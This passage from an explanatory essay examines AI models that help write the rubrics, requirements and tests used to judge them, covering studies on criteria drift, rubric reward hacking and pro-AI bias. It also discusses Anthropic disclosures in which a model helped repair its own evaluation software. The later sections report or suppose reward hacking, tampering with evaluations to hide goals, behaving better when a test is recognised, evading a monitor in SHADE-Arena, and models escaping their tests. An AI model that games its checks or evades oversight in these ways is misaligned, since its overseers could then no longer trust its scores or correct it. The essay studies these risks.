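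The human rubrics had some advantage because people had also judged which answers were better. To limit this, the annotators wrote their criteria from the request alone. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where model-written rubrics captured the general aim of a question but missed clinical criteria that people had included.

*R2-Write* (2026) reports a more favourable result for model-written rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote criteria for creative writing and reports, three other models applied them, and human experts agreed with about 90% of the resulting evaluations. However, the experts were reviewing scores and reasons that a model had already given, which works well for finding wrong scores but poorly for noticing missing criteria.

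### Criteria that change during grading

Criteria written by people have a different weakness, because people often don't know what they want until they have seen some results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In their study, nine people who worked with language models tried EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and the user grades a sample of outputs. Most evaluated a model that picked out named things, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

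Eight of the nine participants were pleased with GPT-4's suggestions. But as they graded, five wanted to add criteria for faults they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people began with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After seeing the outputs, they wanted to require this of most items instead of all. Others found that a rule against hashtags was ambiguous. Given "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to pick out "Nike" and another wanted it to pick out nothing. GPT-4 wrote the same check for both, which only looked for the # sign.

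A metric fixed in advance would have missed what these people learned from grading, which is a drawback of the sealed-envelope approach that Armstrong and colleagues describe. But the relaxed rule about proper nouns was also easier for the model to satisfy. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people in this position are discovering their real criteria or adapting to the outputs they happen to see, and does not settle the question. Some newer tools build on this drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which derives scoring rules from examples instead of having users state them at the start.

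Another experiment suggests that some parts of a judgement are safer to hold fixed than others. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times, and its two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. But the importance the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable.

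Between the two rounds, the experimenters tuned a model to the first round's ratings and used it to select new ideas. The apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they adjusted for how ratings had changed for the idea rated in both rounds. An organisation could therefore set in advance which qualities matter and how much, and include an unchanged example in every round to check whether its graders have become more generous.

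### Training on self-written problems

A flawed test does more damage if developers train a model on the results. In self-play, a model writes problems and then learns by trying to solve them. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, does this without any human-written problems. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains that the model writes programming tasks and a computer runs the code to check the solutions.

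The computer protects against wrong answers but not useless questions, so developers filter the problems, usually by difficulty. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the model attempts each problem eight times, and the researchers discard those it always or never solves. *CompassPlay* (2026) also uses an outside standard. It rewards the problem-writer when learning from its problem should also help with a fixed set of other people's problems that the problem-writer can't see.

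Without such safeguards, self-play tends to break down. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that collapse is normal when developers don't control which problems enter the training data or don't tie the reward to anything real. The danger is greater in fields where computers can't check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that models in these fields favour neat, familiar tasks over rare and demanding ones. Xu and colleagues measured a similar tendency in the translation texts. This tendency doesn't depend on a reward for easy tasks, unlike the lenient tests that Farquhar and colleagues found.

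### Training on model-written rubrics

For open-ended questions, developers can use scores from a rubric as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on medical and science questions. An automated process had generated the rubrics, and another model judged which criteria each answer met. AI therefore set the criteria and scored the answers, though the loop was less direct because the model being trained did neither.

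With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. A panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly counted as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these criteria early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, which the model hadn't trained on, the score with GPT-OSS-120B was still rising when it reached 0.316 at the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini, it peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of what it had gained.

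By the doctors' criteria, training on machine-made rubrics with a good judge improved the model. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the training rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubrics, the judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The judges are themselves models with their own biases, so doctors might have objected less to the length of the answers, though not to the factual errors.

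A likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% depended on whether the content was correct or on what the answer left out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can go wrong. People find this hard too, and 76% of the weight in HealthBench also rewards inclusion. A rubric for the housing office's chatbot might ask for a polite tone and the tenant's place in the queue, and the chatbot could learn to provide both without helping a tenant get a broken boiler fixed.

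A model rewarded for meeting its own rubric can earn the reward easily by writing trivial criteria. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) addresses this by also rewarding the model for meeting an external rubric. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the model that writes the rubric searches for information first, because a rubric written from memory can't cover what the model doesn't know. This is the same idea as basing a software test on a published standard.

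Some developers also revise rubrics during training, a deliberate form of criteria drift. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria, including a rule against unnecessary detail, as the model develops new faults. Revision can also favour criteria that are easy to check. As the rubrics in *EvoLM* (2026) evolved, the share of criteria that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Small judge models apply such criteria more reliably, but the values that are easiest to check may not matter most.

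*RARE* (2026) tested directly whether revision helps. At three points in training, the researchers made two copies of a model that was learning to write scripts. They trained one copy for 20 more steps on the existing rubric and the other on a version they had revised in light of the model's recent outputs. Each time, the revised rubric led to better scripts, as scored by GPT-5.4 on a separate set of measures that never changed. If the researchers had used the revised rubric for scoring as well as training, a more lenient rubric would have looked like an improvement in the model.

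## Studies of AI advice, needs assessments and requirements drafts

Someone has usually decided what the problem is and what kind of remedy it needs before anyone writes a rubric or a benchmark. Models can influence that decision too. If a model tends to recommend AI when asked for advice, the housing office might have ended up with a chatbot regardless of what its tenants wrote.

### How often models recommend AI

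In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. A typical question was "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" None of the 100 questions mentioned AI, but AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists. When it appeared, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first. Nearly every list about studies or startups included AI, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

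Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. A list of promising startup ideas in 2026 would look odd if it left AI out. The wording of the questions probably matters as well. They all asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and the researchers cite another study in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. A question about what tenants lack would not ask for the most promising options.

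The researchers needed correct answers to measure bias, so they used salaries. They took 1,002 AI jobs from US government records and matched them with 1,002 other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models estimated each salary from the job title and a few other details. On average, their estimates were 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

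The researchers then swapped the titles in 495 of the matched pairs and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the models' estimate by 10.2%, but according to the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models therefore added roughly 7% more for the title than the recorded pay difference justifies (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

However, the records give the "prevailing wage", which is meant to reflect usual pay for an occupation in an area, not the salary for a particular job. If AI jobs pay more than is usual for their occupation, the records understate the difference, and some of what looks like error by the models could be correct.

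A second test used the number of degrees and other credentials that US colleges awarded. Models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than for similar computing programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). The difference fell to about 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year, so the models may favour AI more when they have less information. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so all these results describe quick answers.

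In both tests, all 11 models erred in favour of AI, with a gap of 4.6 to 18.9 points in the salary test. An organisation that asks another company's model for a second opinion may therefore get the same bias. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data and instructions that describe the model as an AI assistant, but did not test them.

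None of these tasks was a needs assessment, because the researchers never gave a model evidence about a group of people and asked what those people lacked. A model that overestimates a salary by 10% might recommend too many chatbots, but the salary test can't show how many, or whether the model would still recommend too many after reading hundreds of complaints about broken boilers.

### AI against the alternatives

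A closer test would describe a problem and let the model choose between an AI remedy and something else. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) came fairly close in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*. They gave seven models a series of business dilemmas, including whether to use technology to replace staff or to help them work better. The models consistently chose helping staff over replacing them.

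This doesn't fit the idea that models simply push for as much automation as possible. Romasanta and colleagues think models repeat whatever is fashionable in business writing, where "augmenting" workers sounds better than replacing them. But both options involve technology, so a company that needed neither could not have learned this from the answer.

The answers depended little on the company, which is the more worrying result for a needs assessment. The researchers described organisations ranging from a technology startup to a traditional construction firm, sometimes in detail. Across the seven dilemmas, these descriptions changed GPT-5's share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average. Rewording the question about staff changed it by less than 2%. A needs assessment is supposed to depend on the circumstances of the people it describes, but advice can mention those circumstances in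 every paragraph and still be the same for everyone.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first tested eight models in 2024 by asking how much they would trust an algorithm and a human expert to do each of 27 tasks. All eight gave human experts higher ratings on average. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. The better predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert was the better one in half of the cases.

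A sensible bettor would have chosen the algorithm half the time, but the models chose it 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of cases and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. The models showed no such preference when the researchers described both predictors as algorithms, which suggests that the labels caused it.

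When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the models were much better than the earlier ones at picking the stronger predictor. The remaining preference for algorithms was small and of borderline statistical significance. In the trust ratings, the average gap between experts and algorithms was now close to zero, and the newer models rated the algorithm higher more often than the older ones had. These ratings may be more relevant to needs assessments than the choices between predictors, because a housing office seldom has ten scored predictions from a chatbot and ten from a plumber, so a model that recommends one of them has to rely on a general impression.

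In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the members of company boards voting on 154 proposals. Some proposals would hand executive decisions to AI agents, and others would make ordinary changes to operations. Some of each kind had a fatal flaw, such as breaking a regulation or containing sums that did not add up. Boards approved nearly all the sound proposals, but their votes on the flawed ones depended heavily on the attitude to AI that the researchers had assigned to members.

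| Members' assigned attitude to AI | Flawed proposals approved | Extra approval for flawed AI proposals over flawed ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 86.5% | +27.8 points |
| Practical and neutral | 77.0% | +36.4 points |
| Sceptical | 14.9% | −3.5 points |
| No mention of AI | 51.4% | +8.1 points |

The last row is probably the best guide to what the model does by default. Those boards approved half of the flawed proposals but only slightly favoured the ones about AI. Across all proposals, sound and flawed, the difference was 0.6 points. The instructions therefore mattered much more than any built-in preference, as they did in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets.

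The exact figures should be read with caution. A model wrote the proposals, and the flaws in the AI proposals may have been harder to spot. Every board also read the same analysis from an AI adviser before voting. GPT-4o is an old model. The boards could only approve or reject an AI agent, and could not choose another remedy for the same problem, such as a plumber.

Models may also influence who gets to make such decisions. Mao and colleagues had models compare versions of the same CV that differed only in the candidate's attitude to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred a version that never mentioned AI to one that stressed human checks on AI's work, by a net 62 points out of 100. An organisation that used a model to pick the panel for a needs assessment could exclude the people most likely to question an AI solution.

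### Requirements drafted by models and by people

Requirements written by models do well in comparisons with those written by human analysts. For *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, Hymel and Johnson (2025) recruited 50 people who each had an idea for software. GPT-4 and a freelance project manager each turned the idea into a list of features, and the person who had the idea rated both lists without being told who wrote them. GPT-4's lists averaged 8.45 out of 10 for how well they matched the original idea, compared with 7.35 for the freelancers' lists. Ratings for completeness did not differ significantly. A list cost about $0.06 from GPT-4 and $100 from a freelancer.

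The comparison put the freelancers at a disadvantage. They had one hour and could not ask the client anything, although asking questions is a large part of an analyst's job. The researchers asked GPT-4 for at least 40 features and the freelancers for at least 20. GPT-4's list was always "Document 01", so the order may have affected the ratings. The researchers also worked for Crowdbotics, which sponsored the study. Still, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably write a better list.

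The freelancers' scores also varied much more than GPT-4's, so part of the model's advantage may have come from avoiding very poor lists. This is useful to a client who can't tell a good freelancer from a bad one.

The main limitation for the definition loop is that the clients rated how well each list matched their initial idea. If that idea was a mistake, a list that repeated it would have scored well, and an analyst who questioned it might have scored badly.

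Many teams write requirements as user stories, which are single sentences of the form "As a parent, I want to enrol my children so that they can attend camp." *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) compared user stories for summer camp management software written by ten models from 2024 with those written by students and experts. The models' stories were similar to the human ones in style and in how much of the experts' list they covered. But they were less varied, and fewer of them met the researchers' quality criteria, often because they were vague about the feature or the reason for it.

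The coverage result is less certain than it sounds because software counted a need as covered if any story was similar enough in meaning. When people checked pairs above the lower of the two thresholds, they agreed that the stories meant the same thing in only 72.5% of cases, so some needs counted as covered were probably missing.

*From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) compared 1,000 model-written stories with 200 written by people and also found the models' stories well structured but more repetitive. Repetition can hide omissions. If 30 analysts write different lists, one may include a need that the others overlooked, whereas running the same model 30 times costs little but may produce much the same list each time.

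Readers can't reliably tell from a requirement's style whether a person or an AI wrote it. In *ReqBrain* (2025), evaluators could not reliably distinguish requirements written by a specially trained model from those written by people. Hymel and Johnson's clients gave an average rating of 8.52 to lists they believed a person had written and 7.38 to lists they attributed to AI, regardless of who had actually written them. The clients may have marked down lists they thought were AI-written, or they may have assumed that good lists must be human-written.

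Models can also improve requirements that people have already written. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 users of programming software to each write five requirements for a new version. GPT-4o then rewrote the requirements. Most participants thought the rewrites were clearer, gave better reasons and matched their intentions more closely than the originals. In 43% of cases, the rewrite added something that the participant had not mentioned but considered important.

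This is good evidence that people like the rewrites, but weaker evidence that the rewrites are more accurate, because nobody built the software or asked other users what they needed. The participants also knew that AI was involved, and all had experience with the kind of software they were describing. Tenants writing to a housing office might find it harder to tell whether a polished paragraph about "service responsiveness" was what they had meant.

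### Well-formed requirements that are still wrong

Suppose the housing office's model drafts this requirement: "The system shall send a first reply to each tenant enquiry within 60 seconds of receiving it." A guide from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) lists nine characteristics of a good requirement, and this one does well on most of them. It contains a single idea and has one clear meaning. Engineers can build a system that meets it, and testers can check that they did. It also leaves the choice of technology open, since it doesn't mention a chatbot.

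The tenants still need someone to mend their boilers. Two of the nine characteristics could expose the mistake: whether the requirement is necessary and whether it is correct, which in INCOSE's guide means that it accurately represents the need it came from. Both depend on facts about the tenants that the sentence doesn't contain.

Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, used a version of these criteria to compare three models' judgements with those of systems engineers. They left out "correct" because checking it requires knowledge of the field and of the analysis behind the requirement, and they thought AI could not yet do this reliably. They kept necessity, renamed "essential", but recommended that people take the lead on it. The models could help more with vague words, missing units and sentences that combined two requirements. This division leaves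 people with the questions that could reveal a specification error.

The engineers and the models judged 20 requirements for a system that tracks surgical instruments. Levy and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with individual engineers 85% of the time, and the other two models 45% and 48% of the time. The 85% can't be right as described, because the counts in the paper show that the engineers disagreed with one another so much that even the best possible set of 20 judgments would have matched only about 69% of theirs.

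The figure may instead measure agreement with the majority of engineers. If so, a tool that rejected everything would have scored 90%, because the majority found fault with 18 of the 20 requirements. The study is therefore poor evidence that any of the models could tell good requirements from bad ones. The researchers also chose requirements on which the models disagreed, so the scores may not apply to ordinary requirements.

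Comparing the reasons for revision is more informative. Even when the models and the engineers both flagged a requirement, their reasons could differ. The models tended to cite formal rules, while the engineers were more concerned with ambiguity, missing context and the requirement's purpose. All three models are old, and newer ones may reason more like the engineers, but someone would still need to tell them about the boilers.

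### Needs assessments and simulated respondents

None of these researchers asked a model to draft a needs assessment for a real community and then compared the draft with what fieldworkers found, so their results can't show which groups or needs a model would miss in a clinic, a refugee camp or a school.

Marston and colleagues' study of invented refugee interviews comes closest, but it tests only whether models recognise a need that is already in the text. It can't show whether people who find a need embarrassing or dangerous to mention would agree to an interview.

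A model can read every word it receives and still miss people who are not in the data. Suppose 200 of the housing office's tenants have damp walls, and half have given up writing about it. A perfect analysis of the emails would find 100 of them. A human analyst with the same emails would do no better, but might think to visit some tenants. To find out how much the model had missed, the office could visit a random sample of tenants who had never contacted it and compare their problems with the report.

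Asking a model to play the missing tenants would be cheaper. Researchers already use simulated people to test requirements interviews, as in Quattrocchi and colleagues' experiment. In the original version, 30 students interviewed a researcher who played the customer and had a list of 53 user stories. In the new version, 30 copies of a model interviewed another copy of the same model, which had the same list. Both versions measure how much of the list an interviewer can recover, but they can't reveal needs missing from the list.

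The simulated clients in Li and colleagues' programming experiment had the same limitation. It does no harm in that experiment, because the list defines the right answer, but in a needs assessment the organisation is still trying to find out what belongs on the list. Without a list, a simulated tenant can only give answers that seem plausible for the kind of person described in the prompt.

Those answers may also be too favourable to AI. People often distrust algorithms, and in the human study that Bo and colleagues adapted, respondents trusted the human expert more than the algorithm in 77% of tasks. The newer models were close to neutral on average, and the researchers warn that they may be less suitable for simulating people. If the housing office asked simulated tenants about a chatbot, they might accept it more readily than real tenants would.

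Whoever writes the prompt also influences the answers. Mao and colleagues' simulated boards approved between 15% and 87% of the same flawed proposals, depending on how the prompt briefly described the members' attitudes. A supplier could, perhaps unintentionally, describe "typical tenants" in a way that produced almost any result in this range.

### What reviewers notice in a draft

Organisations often rely on a person to approve what a model has drafted. This works less well if the draft anchors the reviewer, pulling their judgement towards what is already on the page, or if people notice mistakes in a draft more easily than omissions.

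Participants in Mircea and colleagues' study reported factual or logical errors in only 7 of the 130 rewritten requirements. The ten most experienced participants reported errors in six (12% of the rewrites they read), and the other 16 reported errors in one (about 1% of theirs). The researchers think that experienced users were more alert to errors. The model may also have made more mistakes with experienced users' requests, which could have been more specialised. If the researchers are right, approval from someone who doesn't know the field well provides little protection against such errors.

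The additions that participants liked are harder to interpret. A participant who called a new detail important may have recognised a real need or may just have accepted a reasonable suggestion. To tell which, the researchers would have had to ask another group to revise its requirements without AI, then check whether it added the same details.

Participants had also just written the original, so they had a good chance of noticing anything the model had dropped. Twenty of the 26 said that their rewrites had lost nothing important, although elsewhere nine participants mentioned lost meaning or a shift in focus. Someone reviewing a needs assessment has no original to compare it with, so nothing on the page would show them that the model had left out the tenants with damp walls.

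Reviewers can also gain confidence in a draft for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Adapt the Object to the Subject*, Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026) showed 31 practitioners requirements from public collections and requirements that GPT-5.5 had written to suit each person's line of work. The practitioners felt more confident about acting on the tailored ones, mainly because these seemed more like requirements from their own jobs. Their confidence did not change when a model added defects such as vague or subjective wording.

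The practitioners were not looking for defects, so this doesn't show that they would have missed them if they had looked. They may also have been right not to worry. The researchers describe an earlier experiment in which passive wording caused students serious trouble with unfamiliar requirements, and a company study in which it was practically harmless because the staff knew what the requirements meant. But a reviewer may lack that knowledge. A manager at the housing office, for example, may find a report about reply times familiar and still know very little about the state of the boilers.

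Reviewers may also have little help. *ImReq* (2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners, mainly from smaller companies in Thailand. Nine had encountered incomplete requirements, but none used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review requirements.

People may find omissions in a draft more easily when something outside it prompts them to look. Grading real outputs did this for participants in Shankar and colleagues' study, and a detailed template did it for participants in Onagh and Nayebi's study.

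None of these experiments measured anchoring directly. A direct test would randomly assign some reviewers to list the needs themselves before reading the model's draft, and others to start with the draft. The researchers could also add ten false needs to the draft, delete ten real ones, and count how many of each the reviewers noticed. An organisation can collect its own list of needs first without waiting for such a test. For example, the housing office could ask ten tenants to write down their three most serious problems before anyone opens the model's report, and then check how many of the 30 answers the report covers.

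## Documented cases at AI developers and public bodies

In the experiments described so far, researchers set up the definition loop on purpose. It also arises in ordinary work, and in February 2026 Anthropic described a case of its own in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the report an AI developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.)

### A model that helped repair its own tests

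According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff working under time pressure used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its tasks, collects the answers and scores them.

Small changes to such software can affect a model's score. Suppose the software counts a task as failed when the model runs out of time, and an engineer asks the model why so many tasks are failing. The model could extend the time limit, drop the slowest tasks or give credit for partial answers. Each change is defensible and raises the score, and an engineer with a deadline may accept the first one that stops the errors.

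This case partly fits the evaluation form of the loop. Anthropic says the model repaired tests and interpreted results, but does not say that the model chose what to test. The company doesn't list the model's changes or say how many a person reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how much the model affected its own scores.

Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the system that measures it. It considered the risk small in this case because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may come to accept code they don't fully understand, and that it was developing mitigations.

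Anthropic reported no harm from the arrangement. Within about a month of the release, it made small corrections to some of the model's scores after improving its software for detecting cheating. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, it fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Better cheating detection could hardly have raised a score, so the fact that all the corrections were downward doesn't suggest that the earlier software favoured the model. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote that software.

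Anthropic relied less than usual on test scores when judging whether Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model's scores had roughly reached the level above which the tests could no longer rule this out, so the company used mainly staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace such a researcher. This evidence didn't depend on the scoring software. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that a small staff survey would not reliably catch new capabilities.

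### Is the reasoning circular?

Anthropic's second reason has been criticized as circular. The company looked for dangerous goals partly by running evaluations, and Opus 4.6 had worked on the software for them. If the model had such goals and had used its access to hide them, Anthropic would still have found no evidence of them, so the lack of evidence doesn't by itself rule out tampering.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that before any testing there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals. The tests catch such a model 90% of the time, and a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

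(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose that a dangerous model with access to the software evades detection in half the cases where the tests would otherwise have caught it. The tests then catch it only 45% of the time, and the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is 2.8%. If it always evades detection, that chance stays at 5%. Access to the software weakens the evidence by an amount that depends on what the model could do with it. The weaker the tests, the more the result depends on the starting figure of 5%, which is what Anthropic's first reason is about.

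Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published a few days after the card, argues more fully for a low starting figure. People had used earlier models widely, including the similar Opus 4.5, without seeing signs of dangerous goals. The company also argues that its training gives models little reason to seek power, and says its researchers found it hard to produce subtly misaligned models deliberately. None of these arguments depends on Opus 4.6's own test results. However, METR thought the two models differed too much in scale and training for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

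The argument about training also relied partly on a Claude model. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 its training code and asked it to score each training environment (a type of task on which a model practises) from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking. No environment that was successfully scored got above 18. METR learned that scoring had failed for 4% of environments, which people then checked in a basic way. METR also thought the instructions should have asked more explicitly about the incentives that each task's scoring created. The low scores are less reassuring if Opus 4.5 may not have looked closely enough at those incentives, which were the most relevant part of the task.

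A better reply to the charge of circularity is that Anthropic also drew on reports from people who had used the model in their work, studies of its internal workings, and outside testing. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The model's work on the test software could not have affected that experience. Anthropic accepts that a very patient model could in principle behave well for months to avoid discovery, but thinks it very unlikely that models would reach that point without earlier failures exposing them.

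Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its assessment. METR was uncertain about this, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model's ability to recognise tests wasn't distorting the results much, but added "Yet." Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

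The dispute over circularity and both reasons in the system card concern deliberate steering, but a shared blind spot can arise without hidden goals. A model that misunderstands what a test is for may repair it wrongly in good faith, much as the models in Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's experiment wrote tests that treated bugs as correct behaviour. Anthropic's risk report counts innocent mistakes among the possible causes of harm, but evidence that a model means well is little help in estimating how often it makes them.

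METR's review mentions one evaluation that went wrong. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the result and slightly more worried about undetected problems in the other experiments. Nobody has said publicly what caused the error or whether the model had worked on that test. An ordinary mistake seems more likely than deliberate interference by a model trying to appear safe, because the error apparently made the model look more dangerous than it was.

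### Models as investigators, judges and reviewers

Anthropic's models also run and grade tests of other Claude models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's broadest alignment test, describes about 1,150 scenarios written by hand. An investigator model plays out each scenario with the model being tested, inventing the user's messages and the results of any actions. A second model then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 qualities, including honesty and safety. An audit takes 2,300 sessions, far more than people could conduct for every release.

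Because the scenarios are written by hand, people define part of the problem. However, the investigator model determines how each scenario develops, and the judge model determines what counts as dishonest in each conversation. If both miss a kind of behaviour, running more sessions won't reveal it.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Its previous model, Opus 4.7, had a large part in them. Opus 4.7 summarised records of the new model's training so that staff could look for worrying behaviour, and it scored how well the new model followed the principles Anthropic had written for it. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training also took part in the behavioural audit, alongside another Claude model, Mythos Preview.

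This is less circular than a model grading itself, but the judge and the judged come from the same company and share much of their training. Anthropic acknowledged that some scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and it checked whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. That is a sensible test for favouritism, but it can't detect a shared blind spot, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the author will miss it whatever the label says. Having people or another company's model rescore a sample of the same conversations would be a better test for shared blind spots.

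The findings on Opus 4.8 are mixed for anyone who wants to use such a model to maintain tests. It was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to fail to report flaws in code. But Anthropic's examples of where it fell short of human researchers include making things up and skipping easy checks. The company also saw some signs that the model reasoned about how its answers would be graded, but thought this had modest effects on its behaviour.

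Anthropic has also had models review its assessments. Mythos Preview read a nearly finished draft of the Opus 4.8 card, along with internal discussions about it. Its review found the assessment mostly accurate but recommended that Anthropic acknowledge that none of the tests looked for a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons. This shows that a model can notice what an assessment leaves out, though access to the internal discussions may have helped. The review can't show what Mythos Preview itself overlooked.

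The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in the summer Anthropic gave a newer model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the company's August 2026 risk report. Mythos 5 was one of the main models assessed in the report, so it was reviewing an assessment of its own risk. The review is still useful if staff treat it as a list of possible problems to investigate, but a lack of objections would be poor evidence that the assessment was sound.

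Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers safeguards relevant to the problem disclosed in February, including monitoring models during training and evaluations, isolating them from other systems, and reviewing proposed code changes. Monitoring might catch a model tampering with a test. A faulty repair that looks reasonable is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to understand what the test was meant to measure.

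In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Events outside the written argument changed the conclusion, as a good check on the loop should be able to do. The Next Web also mentions that OpenAI disclosed two more models escaping their tests. Those were containment failures, and they don't show whether the models had helped to write or grade the tests. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic because it has described them publicly, so they are not evidence that other developers depend less on their own models.

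By September, Anthropic was using some of these incidents to improve its tests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, though it says the testing "still has limits". A scenario based on a real incident is a form of grounding, because the failure happened whether or not a model would have suggested it. Opus 5.5 achieved the best result so far on the behavioural audit. METR's outside evaluation of the release (2026) did not assess alignment, so it is not evidence for or against that result.

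People still decide what the results mean. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's newest system card, reports that by November METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. With figures this close to 2, whether the company has passed the doubling threshold could depend on the definition of "pace". Mowshowitz calls such decisions "a function of vibes", made by gathering a lot of data and then judging by feel, but thinks most of them turn out well.

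Anthropic also writes and revises the thresholds used to judge its models. Shortly before it released Opus 4.8, it reworded its threshold for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons. The test had been whether a model could significantly help a capable team, and it became whether a model could replace scarce world-leading experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its arguments about earlier models would hold under either version. Nothing suggests that a model proposed the change. But an organisation that can redefine the standards it is judged by has a conflict of interest even when no AI is involved, and having a model draft those standards would add to it.

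### Drafting requirements at the US Defense Department

The US Department of Defense has published a guide, which it calls a *Play*, for its software teams on writing requirements with generative AI. The guide covers more of the loop than Anthropic's disclosure does. It suggests using AI to summarise stakeholder interviews, break a statement of needs into features, and rewrite requirements to be clearer and easier to test. It also gives sample prompts that ask a model to suggest measurable success criteria and test cases.

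A team could therefore use one model to summarize needs, draft the requirements, define the measure of success and write the tests. The guidance does not require a different tool or team to write the tests, nor does it prohibit the tool that drafted the requirements from building the system.

It does have other safeguards:

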